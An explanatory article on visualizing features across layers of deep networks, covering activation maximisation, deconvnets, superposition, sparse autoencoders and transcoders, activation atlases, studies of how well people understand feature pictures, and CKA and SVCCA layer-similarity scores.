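# Cross-layer visualization of deep networks

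## Filters, features and how one of them is pictured

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the numbers that earlier layers produced. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers. Nobody decides beforehand what an intermediate number should represent, so people have to work out afterwards what the network has learned. One common way is to make a picture of what some part of the network responds to. Most such pictures show one part of one layer. Cross-layer visualization relates parts at different depths. It may show which early parts feed into a later one, or whether a feature in one layer is the same as a feature three layers later.

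Suppose a picture made from a middle layer of a photograph classifier plainly shows a wheel. A viewer can conclude that something in that layer responds to wheels, but can't tell what the earlier layers supply to produce that response (perhaps circles, spokes, or dark rubber against a road) or what the later layers do with it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives part of the answer for InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. It describes a unit in layer mixed4c that responds to cars. The unit's connections to earlier layers favour wheels at the bottom of the region it covers and windows at the top. The researchers learned this by studying the connections, and could not have learned it from a picture of the wheel.

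### Layers, units and features

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images until recently, receives a photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of learned weights. A layer slides the filter across the grids, multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them at each position, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Each filter's results form a two-dimensional map called a channel, and each number in the map is an activation. A unit is one computing element of a layer and may be a single neuron or, in an image network, a whole channel.

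Many of the experiments in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) use a network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, which move across the image in steps of 2 pixels. A pooling step then keeps only the largest activation in each 3-by-3 window, again in steps of 2, and leaves 96 channels of 55 by 55 numbers.

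The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can affect it. A first-layer activation has a receptive field 7 pixels wide. Pooling combines three neighbouring positions that lie 2 pixels apart, so the field grows to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels, and neighbouring positions now lie 4 pixels apart. A filter five positions wide in the next layer would cover 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels. After a few more layers the field covers much of the photograph, so a late channel, unlike a first-layer channel, can respond to a whole dog.

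Language models, and many newer vision models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words, in text) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream: the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything that the layers so far have added to it. A block of the network first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token by itself. If r is the stream before the block and r′ the stream after it, then

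m = r + attention(r and the streams of earlier tokens)

r′ = m + MLP(m)

Inside the MLP block, one matrix turns m into a longer list of neuron values, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the stream's length. The block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These neurons are the transformer's units. The stream has no units in the same sense because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating its coordinates together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it would not change the model's behavior.

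A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of the units (or coordinates) of one layer. Features found in real networks include wheels, curves and Polish surnames.

### Ways of picturing one unit

One can draw a first-layer feature by printing its filter's weights directly as a tiny colour image. A first-layer filter of the size above has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel it covers. The images mostly show edges at various angles and contrasts of colour. A second-layer filter has a weight for each of 96 channels at every position, and these channels don't correspond to colours. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that visualization was common but "mostly limited to the 1st layer", because only first-layer features could be projected onto pixels. One can still print the later weights as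 grey grids. The slides for Georgia Tech's deep learning course *CS 4803 / 7643* include such grids, described as "not that interesting".

Activation maximisation gets round the difficulty by asking for an image instead of a filter. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. One holds the weights fixed and searches for the input that makes the chosen unit respond most. For a channel, the response to maximise is the mean over all positions:

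best image = the x that maximises [ mean over positions p of a(p, x) − λ R(x) ]

Here a(p, x) is the channel's activation at position p when the input is x, R(x) is a regulariser that penalises images that don't look like photographs, and λ is the regulariser's weight. The search starts from random noise. At each step, it computes how a small change to each pixel would change the bracketed expression, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the expression.

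One can solve activation maximisation by hand for a first-layer unit at a single position. Let the unit have weights w and response w · x, and let R(x) be the squared length of x. The patch that maximises w · x − λR(x) is then x = w / (2λ), a scaled copy of the filter, so activation maximisation and printing the filter give the same picture where both are possible. With λ = 0 there is no best patch, because a brighter copy of w always gives a larger response. Deeper units have no such formula, since the effect of a pixel depends on all the other pixels.

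A regulariser matters more for preventing meaningless patterns than for keeping the image within bounds. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that a search without one produces an image full of fine patterns that strongly activate the unit but appear in no photograph. They do not claim to understand fully why, but part of the cause seems to be that pooling, and filters that move several pixels at a time, imprint a checkerboard on the pixel-by-pixel gradient. Some of the many remedies penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. Others train a second network to produce realistic images and search only among those. This gives the most photographic results but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what from the second one. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*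 (2015) combined several regularisers in a free tool that also displayed activations live from a webcam. *Feature Visualization* relied largely on random movement. At each of 2,560 steps, its procedure shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, turned it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again, which gave little advantage to patterns that activated the unit only at one exact alignment.

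The alternative is to search real data. Researchers run many images through the network and keep the image patches that activate the chosn channel most. The same method works for text, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) interprets features of language models by displaying the inputs that activate them most. These examples are always realistic, but they don't show which part of the example mattered, since things that occur together in photographs also occur together in the examples. Optimised images can have the opposite problem of showing too narrow a range of what activates a channel. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one channel of layer mixed4a seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, but they all had fur texture. The photographs that activated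 the channel most were consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Zeiler and Fergus proposed a third way, which starts from a real image and traces one activation back to the pixels that produced it. They called the device a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It sets every other activation in the layer to zero and then undoes the layers one at a time, with three operations in each:

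1. Unpooling. Pooling discards all but the largest value in a window, so on the way up the method records where that value stood. If a window held 1, 5, 2 and 0, pooling passed on the 5 and the record (a "switch") notes the second place. On the way down, the value goes back to the second place and the other three become zero.
2. Rectifying. A ReLU removes negative values from the reconstructed signal, since the activations of the layer below were never negative.
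3. Filtering. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread the signal over the layer below.

Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, differs from the deconvnet mainly at the second step. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the forward activation was negative, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative.

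Because the switches come from one image, the output looks like a fragment of that image that emphasizes the parts that contributed most to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations of each channel in this form, beside the patches they came from. For one fifth-layer channel, the projections highlighted grass in the background of nine patches that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common. The researchers also covered parts of an image with a grey square, and a channel's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure highlighted in its projection.

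### The row from edges to objects

With these methods, researchers could picture any layer they liked, and the pictures changed with depth in a regular way. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Dog faces and birds' legs appeared in the fourth. The fifth had entire objects, keyboards for instance, in widely varying poses. *Feature Visualization* gave this progression its best-known form, a row of optimised images from successive depths of GoogLeNet, which had learned from the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection:

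edges → textures → parts → objects

An appendix shows images for every channel of the network. The row of images has become a standard illustration of how deep learning works, and readers tend to conclude from it that the network combines edges into textures, textures into parts, and parts into objects.

The images do not show that an object channel depends on the parts pictured beside it. Each image comes from a separate search on a separate unit, and the arrows above indicate only the order of the layers. A particular object channel might depend mostly on texture and hardly at all on those parts. Such images are still useful. Zeiler and Fergus used them to find faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, then changed the size and step of its filters and got better classification, though they were judging each layer separately.

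In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. A reader has to work out that one variable means "wheel", another "window" and a third "car" before they can understand the line of code that computes "car" from the other two. In this analogy, the 2017 gallery is a long list of variable names.

### Superposition, and learned features in place of units

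Units are hard to name because one unit can respond to several different things. A channel in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no property common to all three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats and fragments of program code. This ambiguity multiplies across layers. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

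The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions cannot all be at right angles. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours on two neurons, where red activates one, blue the other and purple both, so each neuron responds to two of the three colours. Superposition works well if features are rarely active together. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. When only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives cos 120° = −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the layer loses nothing. When the first two are both active with strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1.

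Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. If the features were active most of the time, a network with room for two kept the two most important and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones at oblique angles. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to large networks. InceptionV1 has at least one case that looks like it. Its mixed4c layer has a clean car channel, but the next layer has none and spreads the response to cars over several channels that respond mainly to dogs.

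If units are the wrong pieces, one can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer and rewrites them as a few active features from a large set. A transcoder does the same for an MLP block, except that it predicts the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write both in the same form:

z = ReLU(E x + b), ŷ = D z + c

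Each entry of z is the activation of one learned feature. The matching row of E (the encoder) is the direction that activates the feature, and the matching column of D (the decoder) is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero. For a sparse autoencoder the target y is x, and for a transcoder it is MLP(x). A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP block, and its features on either side of the block's nonlinearity connect through plain weights. Both models handle one layer at a time. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders extend them to several layers.

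The learned features are easier to interpret than neurons on most measures. Dunefsky and colleagues, judging features without knowing which model each came from, found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. It is less certain that the learned features are the network's own parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that in late layers about half of all feature activations, and often more, came from features that nearly copy a single MLP neuron. Those features reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start. The rest varied much more between runs, so two maps of the same model could have different nodes only because the transcoders started differently. But neurons alone are not sufficient. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder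 feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Few transcoder features in early layers match a neuron, either. Even so, the late-layer results make single neurons more serious candidates for the nodes of a cross-layer map than discussions of superposition suggest, at least in the later half of a language model.

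## Why most feature pictures stay within one layer

Neurons and learned features can both serve as the nodes of a map, but a map also needs lines between them, and the usual pictures supply none. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, observed that explanations of image classifiers often dealt with single images or single neurons. There is an argument that the restriction goes deeper than habit. It has six premises:

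1. The quantity that a feature visualization maximises contains one unit, so the picture holds no information about links.
2. Units at two depths share no coordinates.
3. Nonlinearities make one unit's effect on another depend on the input.
4. Pairs of units vastly outnumber units.
5. A unit in superposition has no single meaning to link.
6. The picture may misrepresent its unit in the first place.

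None of the six is simply false. But each has an objection, and the methods that do relate layers depend on those objections.

### What the picture leaves out

*Feature Visualization* lists the things one can maximise: a neuron at one position, a channel, a layer, or the score of a class. Each lies at a single depth. The optimisation uses the earlier layers, because the gradient passes through them on its way to the pixels, but the finished picture depends only on how the unit's response varies with the image. If someone doubles the weights and bias that produce an earlier channel and halves the weights applied to its output, the connections change but the pictures don't. A ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output, so every later unit responds exactly as before. Two networks could even compute the same response from quite different intermediate channels and still give identical pictures.

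The objective can include more than one unit. *Feature Visualization* shows images that maximise two neurons jointly, but such an image may exist even if no weight connects the neurons. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes fuller use of the other layers. It looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images that activate the unit being visualised. It sorts the activations for the generated and real images, pairs them by rank, and minimises the squared differences. This loss discourages patterns that repeat all over the image, because they would produce too many high values.

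Matching activations alone can add irrelevant features to a unit's picture. Many photographs of birds contain grass, so grass channels would be active in the reference images for a unit that detects beaks, and grass would appear in its picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each earlier activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. They compute relevance by passing the unit's activation backwards and dividing it among the units that contributed to it. In one example from ResNet-50, another image classifier, one earlier unit was active on an animal's ears and another on the background, but only the first was relevant to a later unit that detects ears.

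VITAL thus measures links between layers to draw its picture. The result is still an image of one unit, without the relevance scores that would show which earlier channels mattered. So the first premise is true of the pictures, but not of everything researchers compute to make them.

Another difficulty is that layers have no common coordinates. Channel 40 of one layer has no special relation to channel 40 of the next, since a network with its channels in another order would work equally well. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues faced this problem in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), when they tried to picture whole layers of InceptionV1. They ran a million images through the network and took the layer's activation vector at one random position in each. The UMAP algorithm then laid the vectors out on a plane, with similar ones close together. Carter and colleagues divided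 the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and made a picture of each average. The atlas for layer mixed4c has an area of animal heads, which shades into fur, then legs, then bare ground and water.

Atlases of several layers side by side suggest how concepts develop. Sand and water are separate in layer mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but they seem to have merged in mixed5b. A reader has to match features across layers by eye, because the algorithm arranges each layer separately and puts similar features in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. They add that the atlas doesn't preserve how each activation vector combines many neurons, so it can't show many of the connections even within one layer.

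Transformers partly avoid the difficulty. Their blocks share one residual stream, so a direction in the stream is the same list of numbers at block 3 and at block 10. The dot product of the direction an early neuron writes and the direction a later neuron reads gives a single number for their connection. The neurons inside the MLP blocks still have no common numbering, and a late block may use a direction for a different purpose than an early one. In an ordinary convolutional network, one has to estimate the relation between two layers from data, either for whole layers (with similarity scores) or feature by feature.

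### Links that vary, multiply and blur

In a fully connected layer, a single weight joins two neurons. Hohman and colleagues point out that a convolutional layer forms many two-dimensional maps and sums them, which makes it hard to determine one filter's effect on later layers. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights for each input channel, and some may be positive and others negative.

Nonlinearities add to this. Let u be the activation of an early unit, let g stand for the rest of the image, and let a later value be

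v = 2 ReLU(u + g) − ReLU(u)

If g = 0, raising u from 0 to 2 raises v by 2. If g = −5, the first term stays at zero and the same change lowers v by 2. If both cases are equally common, the average effect of u is zero, even though u changes v by 2 in each case.

For one fixed input, the problem mostly goes away. Each ReLU then either passes its input or blocks it, so the network is linear for small changes, and the effect of u on v is a definite slope. Carter and colleagues use such slopes to label their atlases. They multiply an activation by the gradient of a class's score to estimate how much the activation contributed to that score, then average the result over the images in a cell. In early layers, the averages were very small and the top classes were fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence for a class. A cross-layer view can therefore be accurate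 for one input, but covering many inputs makes it less precise.

Pairs of channels in different layers far outnumber the channels themselves. Hohman and colleagues treat InceptionV1 as having nine main layers. If each had 512 channels, there would be 4,608 channels to picture, which is tedious but feasible. There would also be 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of layers, each with 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs of channels, or about 9.4 million pairs of channels in all. Neighbouring layers alone would account for 2.1 million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that it would cost around 25,000 dollars to test with human participants how well people understand each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units. At the same price per item, testing the 9.4 million pairs would cost about 34 million dollars.

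This is much less of an obstacle for a computer than for a reader. A program can score every pair and keep those that matter for a given class or prompt. SUMMIT and the later systems all prune or group pairs. The resulting picture depends on the rule for what to keep, since readers never see the discarded pairs.

Superposition seems to undermine even a short list, because the remaining lines may join ambiguous units. Carter and colleagues describe some features in the atlases as "multi-use". One responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Its link to the class "great white shark" has no simple label, but it was still informative. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top class became "great white shark", while a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They tried ten patches of this kind,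 each on 1,000 images, and about two images in five changed to the intended class.

The researchers had picked comparisons that looked promising, and they say that many others yield no such patch. Still, the experiment shows that a link from a unit with several meanings can support a correct prediction if someone knows those meanings. A second meaning that nobody has noticed is more worrying. Features from a sparse autoencoder should help with this, to the extent that each has only one meaning.

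### Whether a picture is true to its unit

So far, we have assumed that the picture of a single unit is right. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They consider a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, and they built networks in which this happens.

Their first construction adds a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts. A small added classifier E gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, one can write the rest of the circuit as

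B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

On a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a donut. E is easy to train because the search never produces images that resemble photographs. Geirhos and colleagues changed the pictures of the whole last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small modification, they could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa.

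The second construction, which has no classifier, adds units to a layer of ResNet-50 with biases so negative that they stay inactive on natural images. Visualizations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, large enough to activate the added units, which then dominate the picture. The pictures for all 512 units of the layer were nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

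These results require tampering with a network, so they show what is possible, not what is usual. To test ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues took last-layer units of an unaltered InceptionV1, where each unit's class is known, and compared how the network processes a unit's picture with how it processes photographs of the same class. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, then scaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 that of two photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between pictures and photographs was close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a picture of the cat unit were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

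This is a problem for maps across layers that are made by feeding a picture of a late unit back into the network and drawing lines from whichever early channels become active. For the units in this test, many of those lines would start from channels that photographs of the class don't particularly activate. The test is limited to last-layer units and the 2017 visualization method, and a good picture might legitimately differ from photographs in its fine texture. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this, but object that the mismatch extends into layers that supposedly respond to object parts.

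They also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activations, guarantees little about its response to other inputs. No rule can use this information to predict those responses with a better guarantee than always guessing the midpoint, because for any rule, some network has the same two extremes and makes the rule wrong by at least half the range. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The theorem concerns only guarantees, though. A picture may still be informative about most of the units that training produces, and experiments are needed to determine how informative it is.

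In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could use example images to predict what activates a channel of InceptionV1. For a given channel, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment got 82 per cent right with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs from the dataset. With no reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures for the same arrangement were 72 and 91 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked especially interpretable gave no significant advantage. The test questions also used photographs,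 which may have favoured the photographic examples, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how the network behaves on natural inputs.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can predict the effect of a change, which is closer to what a cross-layer map requires than recognising a likeness. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square in grey-brown or a similar average colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more. With no reference images, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67 per cent, and dataset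 photographs and the other kinds of reference did about equally well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63 per cent. The square can't always cover exactly the part that activates the unit, which limits how well anyone could do, but a gain of seven percentage points is small for pictures that are supposed to isolate causes.

Choosing between photographs was no easier with larger and newer networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With dataset photographs, people scored about 80 per cent on every model, and none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet. In most models, a layer's depth did not predict how well people understood its units. They then made the questions slightly harder for two models by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead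 of the very top. Scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply.

Recent work has found that even the better scores are somewhat inflated. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the choice between two photographs, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a transformer for images. Presumably they could rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher than ResNet-50, which reverses the published order. Borowski and colleagues used the same arrangement, so some of their 82 per cent may also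 reflect elimination. The test with covered squares avoids this problem because it showed only strongly activating references and had a control group that saw no references.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks, in which people either clicked where a feature was active in a new image or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median clicking score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a conventional classifier of similar size. Participants were nevertheless most confident when they described DINOv2's features. Everyone saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heat maps together, so we can't tell from the scores which of these helped. The features came only from each model's final representation, so the study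 didn't test the early and middle layers.

Others have tried to improve the pictures. In *VITAL*'s user study, its images were more understandable than those of earlier methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the covered-square task with 174 participants and units from the output layer. Participants' accuracy differed significantly with the kind of picture they saw, but one group saw no picture, so this alone doesn't show that one method beats another. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce bias from outside the network, and proposes replacing them with a diffusion model, a generator trained on real images. That brings back the older problem of separating the generator's contribution from the network's.

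On balance, pictures of single units are useful for forming guesses but poor at confirming them, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them accordingly. Errors matter more on a map than in a gallery because they accumulate along a path. If a reader names each unit correctly four times in five, and the mistakes are independent, the reader will name all five units in a chain correctly only about one time in three.

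### Four things a line between two units can mean

Even with perfect pictures, a line on a map would be ambiguous. It could stand for any of four relations:

- Correspondence: the two units respond to the same feature.
- Correlation: the two units tend to respond together on some set of inputs.
- Composition: the network computes the later unit from the earlier one, through the weights.
- Influence: changing the earlier unit changes the later one on inputs that the network actually meets.

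A very small network is enough to separate them. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The first layer copies them, so a1 = x1 and a2 = x2. The second layer has two units:

b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1), b2 = a1

Suppose first that the four possible inputs are equally likely. Then b2 corresponds to a1, since both respond only to x1. The unit b1 is a new feature that the network composes from a1 and a2. It equals 1 when both inputs are on, which happens a quarter of the time.

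The mean of a1 is 0.5 and the mean of b1 is 0.25. Both are 1 on a quarter of the inputs, so their covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Dividing by the product of their standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.433, gives a correlation of 0.58. By symmetry, a2 and b1 have the same correlation. A reader couldn't infer from the correlation alone that b1 needs both a1 and a2, or that it is built from other features at all.

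One can measure a unit's influence on a later unit by setting the earlier one to zero and observing the later one. Setting a2 to zero changes b1 only on the input (1, 1), where b1 falls from 1 to 0. On (0, 1), a2 is equally active, but b1 is already 0. So a2's influence on b1 depends on a1, consistent with the third premise.

Now suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, as wheels and car windows nearly are in photographs of cars. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, so all four units give identical responses. Units a2 and b2 therefore correlate perfectly although no weight connects them, and no statistic of the responses can separate the copy from the composed feature. Joint visualization cannot separate them either, because if the search may use any values between 0 and 1, the input (1, 1) maximises a2 and b1 together, and also a2 and b2 together. An intervention does separate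 them, since setting a2 to zero on (1, 1) turns b1 off and leaves b2 unchanged, but it creates a state, a1 on and a2 off, that never occurs in the data.

Finally, we add a third unit to the first layer, a3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), and connect it to b2 with a weight of 5, so that b2 = a1 + 5a3. The largest possible sum of the inputs is 2, so a3 is never active. The table compares the pair a3 and b2 with the other pairs.

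| Earlier and later unit | Weight | Correlation, four equally likely inputs | Correlation, x1 always equal to x2 | Of the four inputs, how many change the later unit when the earlier is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and b2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a2 and b1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 and b2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a3 and b2 | 5 | undefined, since a3 never varies | undefined | 0 |

A map drawn from the weights would give a3 the thickest line in the network, although a3 has no influence for any of the four real inputs. Large language models have similar connections between their learned features, known as interference. The unit a3 can also spoil a picture, much as the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues do. Suppose activation maximisation can set each input to any value between 0 and 2. The gradient first pushes x1 up to 2. If x2 started above 1, the sum then exceeds 3, a3 switches on,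 and the search pushes x2 up as well. It ends at (2, 2), where b2 = 2 + 5 × 1 = 7, and the picture shows x2 at full brightness, although x2 has no effect on b2 for any of the four real inputs. If x2 started below 1, a3 stays off and x2 never moves. If the network ever did receive (2, 2) as an input, a3 would supply five sevenths of b2's response.

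## Comparing whole layers

A reader could check every pair of units in the network with two inputs. A real network has millions of pairs, and unit numbers in one layer don't correspond to those in another, so researchers often compare whole layers instead. They either reduce each pair of layers to a similarity score or draw every layer in one set of coordinates so that a viewer can follow changes by eye. These methods don't have to match individual units, but they also can't establish which unit corresponds to which.

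### Scoring a pair of layers

The usual scores compare two layers using their activations on the same n images. The first layer's activations form a matrix X, with one row per image and one column per unit. In a convolutional layer, each position in each channel gets its own column. The second layer's activations form a matrix Y, whose rows correspond to the same images but which usually has a different number of columns. The mean of each column is then subtracted from its entries.

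Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compare two such matrices by first discarding the directions in which each layer's activations hardly vary, keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance. They then find the combination of directions in one layer and the combination in the other that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. The directions also seem to matter for the network's accuracy, which hardly fell when Raghu and colleagues restricted a layer of 512 neurons to 25 directions.

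They also used a variant of the method to compare each layer of an ImageNet classifier with the score of a single class. Similarity to "fire truck" rose earlier in the network than similarity to any of four dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had nearly the same curve. This fits the finding in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) that early layers can separate broad groups of classes, while later layers develop the features that separate individual classes.

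SVCCA ignores how strongly each of the remaining directions varies, so stretching one of them doesn't change the correlations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that, with n images, a score that completely ignores stretching can't distinguish between any two layers that each have n linearly independent units. This is because the units in either layer can be combined to produce any list of n values. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network produces 96 × 55 × 55 = 290,400 numbers per image, so such a score could need more than 290,400 images. SVCCA only partly avoids the problem by discarding directions.

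Kornblith and colleagues propose linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other, so the numerator is proportional to the sum of these squared covariances. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

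If xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations that image i produces in the first and second layers, the numerator of CKA also equals the sum, over all pairs of images i and j, of (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ). Each dot product measures how similar the two images' activations are in one layer. CKA is therefore high if the same pairs of images have similar activations in both layers, so the units of one layer don't need to be matched to those of the other.

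Suppose a layer has two units and four images give the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The next layer rotates these points by 45 degrees:

b1 = (a1 − a2) / √2, b2 = (a1 + a2) / √2

Both XᵀX and YᵀY have 4 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so each has norm √32. The four entries of YᵀX are all 4/√2 in size, so their squares add up to 4 × 8 = 32. CKA is then 32 / (√32 × √32) = 1, the highest possible score. But the correlation of b1 is 0.71 with a1 and −0.71 with a2. If a1 stands for wheels and a2 for windows, b2 responds most when both are present, and b1 responds most when there are wheels without windows. No unit in the second layer corresponds to one in the first, so a CKA of 1 shows that the layers are similar but not that their units correspond.

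To make a heat map, one computes CKA for every pair of layers and colours a square grid, with the layers in order along both sides. The diagonal is always 1. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether such scores can match corresponding layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time. SVCCA did so 9.9 or 15.1 per cent of the time, depending on how one averages the correlations, which is about what guessing would give. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, all the scores they tried did reasonably well.

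### What the heat maps show

Kornblith and colleagues used the maps to find out when extra depth stops helping. They repeated the layers of an image network two, four or eight times. In the version with eight times the layers, more than half the layers closely resembled the last one. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations to check whether those layers still contributed anything. The probes' accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

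Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found something similar in ResNets, which are more standard image classifiers in which skip connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. In wide or deep ResNets, a long run of consecutive layers scored as highly similar to one another and formed a bright square on the map, which they called the block structure. It depends on the size of the network relative to its training data, and narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

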